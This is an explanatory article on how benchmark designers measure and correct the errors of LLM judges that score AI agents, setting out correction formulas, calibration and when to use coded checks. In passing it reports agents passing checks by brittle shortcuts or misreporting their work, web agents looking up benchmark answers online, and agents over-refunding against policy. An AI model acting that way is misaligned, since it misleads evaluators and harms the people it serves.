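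With more models, a large gap between the best and worst is more likely to appear by chance. If ten models attempt 100 tasks each and the judge flags 20% of runs, shuffling the labels typically leaves a gap of about 12 percentage points. A designer could easily mistake a gap of that size on a real leaderboard for signal.

Shuffling can't distinguish real information from bias, because both tie the labels to the models. That takes the results of the other tests:

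| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The real labels spread the models no further than shuffled labels do | Noise, or models that barely differ on this behaviour |
| The real labels spread the models further, but human labels or planted failures show different error rates for different models | Bias |
| The real labels spread the models further, the order survives a change of judge, and the error rates are similar for every model | Real information |

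If the ranking changes with the judge, that also suggests bias, but the judges may be interpreting a vague criterion differently. A designer can usually tell which it is by reading the transcripts the judges disagree on.

Planted failures help distinguish between the two explanations in the first row. The designer plants skipped confirmations in every model's transcripts and checks whether the judge catches them. If it reliably does, and rarely flags the original transcripts, the models probably do ask for confirmation about equally often, and the dimension is sound but can't rank them. If it misses most of the planted failures, the flat scores are very weak evidence about the models, and the designer needs a better judge before drawing any conclusion.

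## Can a noisy judge's scores be corrected instead of dropped?

Once people have labelled enough transcripts to estimate a judge's error rates, a designer can use those rates to correct the judge's scores. The correction can give a fair estimate of how often each model shows a behaviour, but it can't fix the verdict on any single run. It works well for common behaviours. For rare ones, the best-known correction can need several times more human labels than using human labels alone.

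### Running the error formula backwards

A judge's flag rate is (1 − specificity) + J × the true rate. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / J

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a 1978 method from medical screening. The numerator subtracts the judge's false-flag rate, and dividing by J undoes the shrinkage. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flagged 6.5% of the careful agent's runs, so the estimate is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 2%. The same correction turns the careless agent's 9.5% into 6%. Both estimates match the true rates.

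In practice, nobody knows the error rates exactly. Estimating the specificity as 0.93, with everything else unchanged, gives a corrected rate of −0.005 / 0.73, or about −0.7%, which is impossible. Estimating it as 0.97 gives 4.5%, more than twice the true rate. Errors in the sensitivity estimate matter far less here. Using 0.70 instead of 0.80 only moves the corrected rate from 2% to 2.3%.

As in comparisons between agents, specificity affects the estimate more than sensitivity does because nearly every run is compliant. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the estimate rises by (1 − x)/J for each unit of specificity and falls by x/J for each unit of sensitivity, where x is the true rate. For the careful agent, a one-point error in specificity shifts the estimate by 1.3 points, and a one-point error in sensitivity shifts it by 0.03 points.

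Rounding a negative estimate up to zero makes it look sensible but doesn't make it more accurate. It can also put several models in a false tie at the top of a leaderboard.

### An interval that includes the calibration error

The human-labelled transcripts used to estimate the error rates are called the calibration set. An interval that treats those rates as exact will be much too narrow, so the paper adds their uncertainty to the variance of the estimate:

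variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − x)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + x² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

Here f is the fraction of the n judged transcripts that the judge flagged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled non-cases and true cases. The first term is the ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from the calibration set.

Suppose the judge reads 1,000 of the careful agent's runs, and people have labelled 100 compliant runs and 100 violations. Treating the error rates as exact gives a margin of ±2.0 points around the 2% estimate. The full formula gives ±5.9 points, and uncertainty about specificity accounts for 88% of the variance. The interval therefore runs from 0% to about 8%, and a leaderboard could not use it to tell the careful agent from the careless one. (The published method also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which helps in small samples and lowers the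 upper end to about 7% here.)

More judged transcripts would barely narrow this interval, so the remaining question is which labels to collect. The paper starts with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind, and then divides the rest in roughly this ratio:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/f − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

For the careful agent, the ratio is 14.4 × 0.5, or about 7 to 1. With 200 labels, that means about 176 compliant runs and 24 violations, and the margin falls from 5.9 to 4.7 points. The rule approximates the true rate with the judge's flag rate, which works poorly when most flags are false. The best ratio is nearer 27 to 1, but it would narrow the margin by only another tenth of a point.

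In 10,000 simulated evaluations using a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw scores almost never did. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But these intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to rank models with similar win rates.

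People could also ignore the judge and spend the same effort labelling a random sample of runs by hand. The paper works out when the corrected judge would beat hand labelling, assuming unlimited judged transcripts. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 does so only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. A judge with both below about 0.85 never does. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of chat comparisons.

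### Starting from the human labels instead

Rogan-Gladen uses human labels only to measure the judge. It ignores how often people found the behaviour in those labelled transcripts, which is useful information if the sample is random. Prediction-powered inference starts from that human figure and uses the judge to improve it. Its refined version, PPI++, is

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled runs − judge's rate on labelled runs)

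Suppose people label 500 of the careful agent's runs, chosen at random, and find 14 violations, or 2.8%. The judge flags 38 of these runs, or 7.6%, but only 6.5% of another 10,000 unlabelled runs. The labelled sample seems to contain a larger share of suspicious runs than usual, so 2.8% is probably a little higher than the agent's true violation rate.

The weight λ determines how far to lower it. Chen and colleagues show that, with plenty of unlabelled runs, the best weight is the share of flagged runs that are real violations minus the share of unflagged runs that are. For this judge, that is 24.6% − 0.4%, or about 0.24, because one additional flag is worth about a quarter of a violation. With 10,000 unlabelled runs it drops slightly to 0.23, and the estimate is 2.8 + 0.23 × (6.5 − 7.6), or about 2.5%. (The original version of the method fixes λ at 1, which would trust the judge too much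 and give 1.7%.)

If the judge is useless, J is zero and so is λ, which leaves the human figure unchanged. Rogan-Gladen would instead divide by zero. This difference has a large effect on how many labels each method needs:

| Aim | Hand labels alone | PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a 2% rate to within 1 point | 750 | 620 | 3,400 |
| Estimate a 50% rate to within 5 points | 380 | 160 | 280 |
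| Tell a 2% agent from a 6% agent (labels per agent) | 370 | 250 | 910 |

These figures use the judge with a J of 0.75, random samples and an unlimited supply of judged runs. The first two rows are for 95% intervals, and the third uses the usual 80% power. Compared with hand labelling alone, PPI++ cuts the variance by 58% at a true rate of 50% but by only 18% at 2%. This reduction has the same formula as the kappa between two independent raters with this judge's error rates, so both shrink as the outcome becomes rarer.

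Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 cases, of which people had labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. The simulations included no true rates below 10%, so they didn't test the rare behaviours that cause the most problems for Rogan-Gladen.

They also used Chatbot Arena votes on three pairs of models, with human labels for 10% of each set. Across 1,000 random splits, PPI++ gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen, the widest of which rules out almost nothing. But 10% of each set is only 41 to 49 votes, and the textbook formula for that many human votes alone gives intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, which is narrower than PPI++'s. The experiment clearly shows that PPI++ is the better correction, but not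 that using these judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, was better than using the human votes alone.

PPI++ has two weaknesses. If people find no violations in the labelled sample, the estimate is zero and the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, which is wrong. It also requires the labelled runs to be a random sample of the runs being scored, or to have weights that correct for uneven sampling. Rogan-Gladen is more flexible, because a designer can use a calibration set that is half violations to score an agent that misbehaves in 2% of its runs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compared methods in simulations, and only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased when the true rate in the calibration set differed from the rate being estimated. This flexibility only covers choosing runs by their true label. If people use the judge's flags to choose which runs to label, Rogan-Gladen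 needs weights too.

### One calibration set for every model

A leaderboard might have 20 models and gain a new one every month. It is tempting to estimate the judge's error rates once, on one model's transcripts, and apply them to all the others. Under Rogan-Gladen, the specificity terms then cancel when one model's corrected score is subtracted from another's:

corrected gap = raw gap / J

A shared correction therefore can't change which of two models ranks higher on a single dimension, as long as J is above zero. It can still correct the ranking on a composite score. In the earlier example where a J of 0.3 put Agent A first, dividing by 0.3 restores Agent B's 15-point lead in policy compliance and puts Agent B first overall.

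That only works if the judge has the same error rates for both agents. The earlier pair of equally careful agents had different flag rates, 6.5% and 9.4%, only because the judge's specificity differed between them. Correcting both with a specificity of 0.95 gives 2.0% and 5.9%. The false gap grows from 2.9 points to 3.9 because the correction divides any gap, real or false, by J.

Fiedler tested this with the exam answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The shared correction used labels from Qwen only, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a newcomer. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as judge, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

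| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

On biology, the shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its interval is far from the true value. The maths result may be more worrying for a designer, because comparing the two models' J values would not have ruled out sharing a correction. Separate calibration removed the false confidence, but on biology Rogan-Gladen's interval was then more than 100 points wide.

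PPI++ did best with the same total number of human labels as the shared correction. It still overstated Gemma's lead on biology, and its interval excluded the true value. The estimate was almost the same with a different judge (+13.7), which suggests that the questions chosen for labelling happened to favour Gemma. When a judge is this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, so its estimate can be off by chance depending on which questions were labelled.

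PPI++ also needs labels for each model. Fiedler proves that if it uses another model's calibration set, the only weight that keeps it unbiased is λ = 1/J, which turns it into Rogan-Gladen. Fiedler advises sharing calibration only once the judge has proved stable across the models in question. Each new model on a leaderboard therefore needs some labels of its own, because checking the judge on existing models can't show how it will treat a new style of transcript.

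A possible compromise is to group transcripts by whatever causes the unequal error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests estimating separate error rates for short and long responses, correcting within each group and combining the results. This could help when a judge misses most successes in long transcripts, as the GPT-4o judge did on web tasks. But it assumes that length explains all of the difference in judge error between models, and the paper leaves the idea for future work.

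### Corrected rates below zero

Negative estimates occur in real audits. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often four language models recommended items that weren't in a given catalogue. An LLM judge compared each recommended title with eight candidate entries, and a person labelled 201 titles to check the judge's accuracy. On MovieLens, a catalogue of films, the judge classified between 0.6% and 2.7% of each model's recommendations as outside the catalogue. After the Rogan-Gladen correction, three of the four rates were below zero.

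Ravikumar attributes the negative rates to the small number of out-of-catalogue titles in the labelled MovieLens sample. There were only three, too few to show how many missing titles the judge overlooks. But the published error figures point to a different cause. They imply that the judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 films that were in the catalogue, a false-flag rate of 2.5%. Subtracting 2.5% from the raw rates of 2.0%, 0.6%, 2.7% and 1.2% leaves only one above zero. The negative rates therefore come mostly from a single label, and with one error in 40, the true false-flag rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%.

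The way the titles were sampled probably made the problem worse. Ravikumar chose titles for labelling partly by an earlier verdict on whether they were in the catalogue. The judge rejected four of the 43 labelled MovieLens titles, but a random sample would have contained about one rejected title. The corrected rates match a calculation that doesn't use weights to adjust for the sampling, and leaving out those weights would exaggerate the false-flag rate.

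The correction worked well on Amazon's toy catalogue, where out-of-catalogue titles were common, and changed the range across the four models from 49.3–61.0% to 44.4–65.4%. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result for all the catalogues. That is reasonable as long as readers know that the MovieLens rates are about the same as the judge's false-flag rate, so those rates can't show whether the models made up any films.

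### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

Maximum likelihood avoids negative rates by considering only values between 0 and 1. It estimates the true rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate together by finding the values that make the observed counts most probable. Those counts are the four cells of the human-labelled table and the judge's flags on everything else. The method is about as precise as PPI++ when there is plenty of data, but it can produce implausible error rates when there are few labels.

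Shen and colleagues therefore use constrained maximum likelihood, which confines the judge's error rates to a plausible range. They use the human labels to compute a 75% credible interval for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-positive rate, then search only within those intervals. The intervals narrow as people add labels.

The limits make the estimate less erratic but can bias it, since a 75% interval should miss the true value about one time in four. When the interval misses, judging more transcripts won't remove the bias. Shen and colleagues also find that when failures are rare, most of the bias comes from a wrong limit on the false-positive rate. At a true failure rate of 2%, an error in that limit biases the estimate 49 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity, the same ratio as in the Rogan-Gladen correction.

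The MovieLens labels show how this could go wrong. One false flag in 40 gives a 75% interval of about 1.5% to 8.5% for the false-positive rate. But the judge flagged only 0.6% of one model's titles, so its false-positive rate on those titles is very unlikely to be as high as 1.5%. The method would keep the estimate from going negative, but its limits would exclude the true false-positive rate for that model.

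Constrained maximum likelihood gave a modest improvement in Shen and colleagues' own tests, where they estimated the errors of a toxic-comment classifier and the share of unsafe answers from a small chatbot. It cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which is roughly the gain from adding 10% more human labels. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group cut the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. Each estimate covers one system, so the results don't show whether the method ranks models correctly.

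### When to correct, relabel or drop

Correction makes sense when the behaviour is fairly common, J is well above zero for every model, and people have labelled a random sample from each model. PPI++ is the best default, and it also works on graded scores, where it adjusts the average human score. Rogan-Gladen is mainly useful when the labelled set contains deliberately chosen violations and can't be reweighted to match a random sample. Whichever method a designer uses, the report should give both the raw and corrected scores, the judge's error rates for each model, and an interval that includes the calibration error.

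Correction also needs many more judged runs than human labels. If each agent has 2,000 runs, people could label about 270 of them and use PPI++ to combine those labels with the judge's scores and tell a 2% violation rate from a 6% one. If each agent has only 300 runs, people could label them all, and no judge scores would need correcting. For a rare behaviour on a small benchmark, relabelling by hand is usually better, though the judge can still help people find likely violations.

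Dropping the dimension from the composite is the right choice when neither method can produce an interval narrower than the gaps between the models. It is also right when annotators can't agree on what counts as a violation, because every correction here treats their labels as the truth. If two annotators differ on a quarter of the runs, as they did over policy compliance on τ²-Bench, a corrected score depends mostly on whose labels the designer used. If annotators agree but the judge's J is close to zero for even one model, the designer can drop the judge and keep the dimension, as long as there is enough money to label it by hand.

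## Which dimensions should be scored deterministically, and which by a judge?

Labelling a dimension by hand for every new model is expensive, so a designer should first find out whether code could score it. Fixed rules give repeatable scores, but only for behaviour that someone specified in advance. A judge can recognise unanticipated behaviour, but it makes mistakes that someone has to measure.

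When a requirement is specific and the evidence is in the software's state, code usually scores it more accurately than an LLM judge. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop applications, had people grade 120 finished runs, then scored the same runs with code and with an LLM judge. The code agreed with the human verdict on 113 runs, and the judge agreed with it on 95. Both used the same checklist, but the judge worked from screenshots and the agent's reasoning, while the code read the application's state directly.

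*AgentLens* (2026) uses code to check, for example, that a coding agent changed no files outside an allowed set. It also has language models review the whole transcript, because an agent can pass such checks with a brittle shortcut or misreport what it did.

On *TimeWarp* (2026), a web benchmark whose tasks leave little room for interpretation, scores from code and from an LLM judge matched 99.87% of the time. The benchmark uses code as its main scorer and keeps the judge for two subjective goals. This makes sense when a judge adds so little, since code is cheaper and always gives the same output the same score.

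### What each method costs

| | Fixed rules | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only what someone specified | Anything visible in the material the judge reads |
| Preparation | A rule or answer key for each kind of task | Instructions, plus human labels for each model |
| Cost per run | Almost nothing | From a fraction of a cent to dollars, depending on the model and the transcript |
| Audit | Anyone can rerun the code and see which condition failed | The judge gives a reason, which may not explain its verdict |

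An LLM judge can be very cheap. Im's GPT-4.1 mini judge cost $5.10 to grade 2,160 τ²-Bench runs with the policy document, or about a quarter of a cent per run. That judge missed nearly all the failures, though, and a better one would cost more. Human labels cost far more. With the best correction, distinguishing a 2% violation rate from a 6% one took about 250 labels per agent. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per transcript and earns $40 an hour, those labels cost roughly $1,700 per agent.

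Writing rules takes more work as the tasks become more varied, while labelling takes more work as the number of models grows. A leaderboard that will grade 50 models on the same tasks can therefore justify a lot of work on rules. A one-off comparison of two models on 200 unrelated tasks may be better scored by a judge or by people. Judges are also better suited to new kinds of failure. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes rule-based checks as reliable but difficult to extend to new categories of risk.

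Rules are easier to audit, but that helps only if someone audits them. Braintrust's faulty `grep` rule was easy to read, but someone still had to look at the transcripts to find the mistake.

### Where judges do well

Judges do best when an expert has already decided what a correct answer contains. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a copy of a hacked computer's disk and asked them to report on the intrusion and plan the repairs. Security experts had broken the ten scenarios into 280 checkpoints, each with its own criteria and evidence, such as a particular scheduled task the attacker had installed. Three judges from different companies then graded the reports of 23 models, giving up to 3 points per checkpoint for detection and up to 2 for the repair plan.

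To test the judges, a security expert graded 60 of the checkpoints on 10 runs each without seeing the judges' scores. The average difference between the expert's and the judges' scores was 0.15 points. Their quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.94. Under this weighting, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point one.

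That is excellent agreement, partly because these judges had the answer key and only had to check whether a report contained the right findings. Without the answer key, Im's judge had to work out whether an agent had handled a request correctly.

The expert and the judges were within one point of each other on 98% of checkpoints, but this is weak evidence of agreement because, on a scale from 0 to 2, a judge that always answered 1 would never be more than a point off. With only one expert, we also can't tell how closely two experts would agree. The 600 graded cases average about 26 for each of the 23 models, too few to rule out errors that favour some models. Wang and colleagues did find that the judges differed mainly in strictness and showed little preference for their own model families, which is reassuring, though all three judges could still share a bias.

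The rule for counting refusals affects the top of this leaderboard more than the judges do. Claude Opus 4.7 leads on detection with 79.0%, but it refused one of the ten scenarios every time, and its average excludes that scenario. Counting the refused scenario as zero would lower its score to 71.1% and move it to eighth place. Both rules are defensible and repeatable.

### Consistent scores on different dimensions

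The same judge can be much steadier on some dimensions than on others. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, most of whom work at the data company Snowflake, used a separate judge prompt for each dimension of an agent's work. Claude Sonnet 4 graded up to 59 research-agent transcripts five times. Krippendorff's alpha measured how well the five gradings agreed. The last column shows how often the judge matched human scores on a three-point scale:

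| Dimension | Alpha over five gradings | Match with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Execution efficiency | 0.934 | 35.6% |
| Tool selection | 0.907 | 86.8% |
| Plan quality | 0.628 | 69.5% |

The judge's scores for execution efficiency, which means avoiding redundant or wasted steps, were the most repeatable of any dimension but matched human scores least often. Jia and colleagues suspect that the judge also deducted points for errors unrelated to efficiency, in which case it was consistently measuring something slightly different. The efficiency scores still correlated with human scores at 0.62, so they aren't worthless, but a designer who looked only at repeatability would trust the wrong dimension.

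Good repeatability on one benchmark may not carry over to another. On 31 transcripts from a coding agent, efficiency had the lowest alpha of the three dimensions tested, at 0.618, even though its scores varied slightly less between gradings than they had on the research transcripts. This is probably because the coding runs were all about equally efficient, which lowers alpha just as rarity lowers kappa.

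Jia and colleagues also used an automated search to rewrite the plan-quality prompt, which raised alpha to 0.814. The more detailed rubric may well be better, but the search rewarded prompts only for reducing variation between gradings, not for accuracy. A designer who tunes a judge this way should then recheck it against human labels.

### Where judges do less well

Some agents' work can't be checked against a list of correct findings. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 852 tasks built from employees' requests to an AI agent at a start-up, such as turning meeting notes into a report or reconciling two spreadsheets. Its main leaderboard compares 32 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that gives the model its tools) on 120 of the tasks.

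Code checks whether the agent delivered the right number and type of files, whether they open, and whether they contain leftover placeholders. A judge scores accuracy, relevance, depth, usefulness and communication. On the full set of tasks, the code gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores between 0.957 and 0.963, with Haiku slightly ahead. The judge's scores for text were 0.813, 0.793 and 0.666, respectively. Nearly any agent can produce a spreadsheet that opens, so removing the judge would make the leaderboard very repeatable but almost useless for comparing these three models.

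Zhong and colleagues then regraded the same work with other judges. Stronger judges were generally harsher, and the judges used different score scales, so their scores can't go on the same leaderboard. Capable judges kept strong systems in the upper tier and weak ones in the lower tier. The middle of the ranking was the least stable, and it moved more for visual work, such as slides and web pages, than for text. As with *MÖVE*, it is safer to read this leaderboard as broad tiers than as 32 separate ranks.

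A small human check found a bigger problem:

| Work | Correlation between two LLM judges | Correlation between main judge and people | Items people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.918 | 0.790 | 24 |
| Visual | 0.866 | −0.259 | 24 |

On visual work, two judges from different companies ranked more than 1,400 items similarly, but the main judge's ranking did not correlate positively with people's on a sample of 24. With so few items, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.2, so the judge's ranking may be unrelated to people's rather than opposed to it. The sample may also cover a narrower range of quality than the full set, which would lower the correlation. Even so, a benchmark designer shouldn't use this judge to rank slides without many more human labels, however well it agrees with another judge.

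### Splitting up a refund policy

Many vague dimensions contain parts that code can score. Suppose a benchmark asks a judge, "Did the agent follow the refund policy?" The designer can split the policy into clauses:

| Clause | Scorer | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order before refunding it | Code | A lookup of the same order comes before the refund call |
| Refund only within 30 days of delivery | Code | The refund date is at most 30 days after the recorded delivery date |
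| Refund the price paid | Code | The amount in the call equals the recorded price |
| Use the original payment method | Code | The payment method in the call matches the order |
| Give a refund when one is due | Code | The task calls for a refund, and the agent issued it |
| Refuse courteously | Judge | The judge reads the customer's request and the refusal |

An agent that refuses everyone would pass the first four clauses, so the designer needs the fifth. Each rule also needs a few test cases, including awkward ones such as an order with two payment methods.

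Some clauses don't fit neatly into either group. If the policy allows late refunds for faulty items, someone has to decide whether "it wobbles a bit" describes a fault. The designer can avoid this by recording in each task whether the item is faulty. Similarly, the designer could give the agent a tool that sends the customer a yes-or-no confirmation form, so that code can check for the answer before the refund. But this makes the task easier, since the agent no longer has to interpret a casual "ok fine".

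Suppose two agents each attempt 400 tasks, and the correct response in 200 of them is to refuse:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that break a coded clause | 12 of 400 (3%) | 28 of 400 (7%) |
| Correct refusals | 192 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
| Refusals the judge considers courteous | 144 of 192 (75%) | 154 of 176 (87.5%) |

Agent A follows the rules better, and Agent B is more pleasant. A single judged score would hide this and measure rule-following less accurately. If the original judge had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 for broken clauses, it would flag 12.1% of Agent A's runs and 14.9% of Agent B's. Detecting the agents' difference in rule-following at the usual standard would then take about 2,330 runs per agent, compared with about 460 using the coded clauses, assuming the code makes no mistakes.

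The judge grades courtesy only when an agent refuses. Agent B gave in on 24 tasks, and leaving these out may raise its courtesy score, because they may have involved the most persistent customers, who are the hardest to refuse politely. A fairer comparison uses only the tasks on which both agents refused. The judge's courtesy scores still need to be checked against human labels for each agent's refusals, but people are more likely to agree on these labels because the question is narrower than before.

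### One score or two

Reporting judged and coded scores separately shows which results depend on a judge. A judge decides 65.1% of the 3,284 scored checks in *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests how several computer-using agents handle conflicts. The paper reports these separately from the coded checks, and the main failures it highlights rely only on code, so those findings would hold even if the judge were poor.

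However, separate columns don't produce a winner, and readers often want one. If a benchmark combines the columns into one score, the weight can decide the result. Agent A leads by 4 points on the coded clauses and trails by 12.5 on courtesy, so it wins only if courtesy has a weight below about 0.24. Testing can't determine the right weight, because it depends on how much the shop cares about courtesy.

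A designer can at least calculate how far judge bias could shift the composite score. With a weight of 0.2 on the judge's courtesy score, Agent A wins by 0.7 points. If the judge could plausibly favour one agent by 5 points, the composite gap could be wrong by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, which is more than Agent A's lead, so the leaderboard should show a tie. A smaller weight reduces this risk but also reduces the influence of any real difference in courtesy. Saturated coded dimensions complicate the choice of weights because they take up weight without separating models.

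*An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) offers a reasonable compromise. It scores a dimension with code wherever code can verify it directly, and uses LLM judges for qualities such as readability. It reports a composite score alongside the score for each category, so users can see whether a low total comes from a failed check or a judge's opinion. It uses the composites mainly to rank programs graded with the same evaluator configuration.

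### Keeping the judge fixed

Scores from different versions of a judge aren't directly comparable, which is partly why *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, uses code as its main scorer. As models improve, designers will want to replace the judge, and doing so makes every earlier score doubtful.

A judge may change even if its model name stays the same. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Princeton's HAL leaderboards, reports that Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version without changing the name. Another service could process consecutive requests at different numerical precisions. These problems affected the agents being tested, but they could just as easily affect a judge.

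A designer can avoid them by downloading an open-weight judge and running it on the benchmark's own servers. The designer then has to maintain the judge, which may be weaker to begin with and will seem weaker still as the agents improve. When it needs replacing, both the old and new judges should grade all the stored transcripts, so that every model has a score from the new judge and readers can see how the ranking changed. For 20 models with 400 runs each, that is 8,000 transcripts, or about $19 at Im's price and $1,900 at a hundred times that price. The new judge also needs its own calibration, but the designer can reuse the existing labels.

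Regrading the runs isn't enough if the judge influenced them, as CrucibleBench's classifier did. A designer who keeps judge labels out of the environment's state may need simpler characters or a separate model to control them, but can then replace the judge without running every agent again.

### Finding behaviours for rules to count

A judge can also be useful without contributing to the score. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-5 search 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks for particular behaviours. It found eight cases in which web agents had found a benchmark's answers online. On τ-bench's airline tasks, agents charged the wrong credit card, and one refunded $200 when the policy allowed $100. The search also showed that an agent supplied with τ-bench had examples from the test in its instructions. The team had to discard its runs with that agent, which had cost about $1,000.

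People checked some of the judge's flags and confirmed 87% of 49 on one benchmark, 94% of 36 on another and all 31 on a third. They didn't measure how many cases the judge missed, so the flags are good evidence that these behaviours occur but much weaker evidence of how often.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend designing a search for rare, serious events to minimise misses, since people can easily check the flags. Some judges that are far too inaccurate to score a leaderboard can therefore be useful for this kind of search. Suppose 20 of 2,000 transcripts contain a wrong refund, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. It flags 217 transcripts, of which 198 are false alarms. People can then find 19 of the 20 wrong refunds by reading those 217 transcripts instead of all 2,000.

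Once people know what to look for, they can often count it with code. Code can detect a wrong refund amount by comparing the tool call with the policy. It could also have handled some of the checks that Kapoor and colleagues gave GPT-5, such as whether an answer was valid Python or whether a results file had the right field names. Those checks don't need a judge, except perhaps to discover the problem in the first place.

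Reading transcripts can also show that the existing rules are wrong. Kirgis and colleagues examined the τ-bench airline tasks and concluded that, because of errors and ambiguities in them, the benchmark had understated by nearly 50% how often frontier agents could solve a task in all five attempts. They recommend storing the grader's input, instructions and decision with each transcript so that others can find such mistakes.

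Some behaviours can't be turned into a rule. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find out why a model did badly on hacking exercises. The model had refused key steps in some runs, so the researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently, especially across model generations. Adding more phrases would help with the models already tested, but the next model might word its refusals differently.

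A rule built like this can have differential error too. If the designer wrote it after reading one model's failures, it may catch that model's way of failing and miss another's, making the model they studied look worst. The designer should look for failures in transcripts from every model before writing the rule. Whenever a new model joins the leaderboard, they should also have a judge or a person read some of the runs the rule passes.
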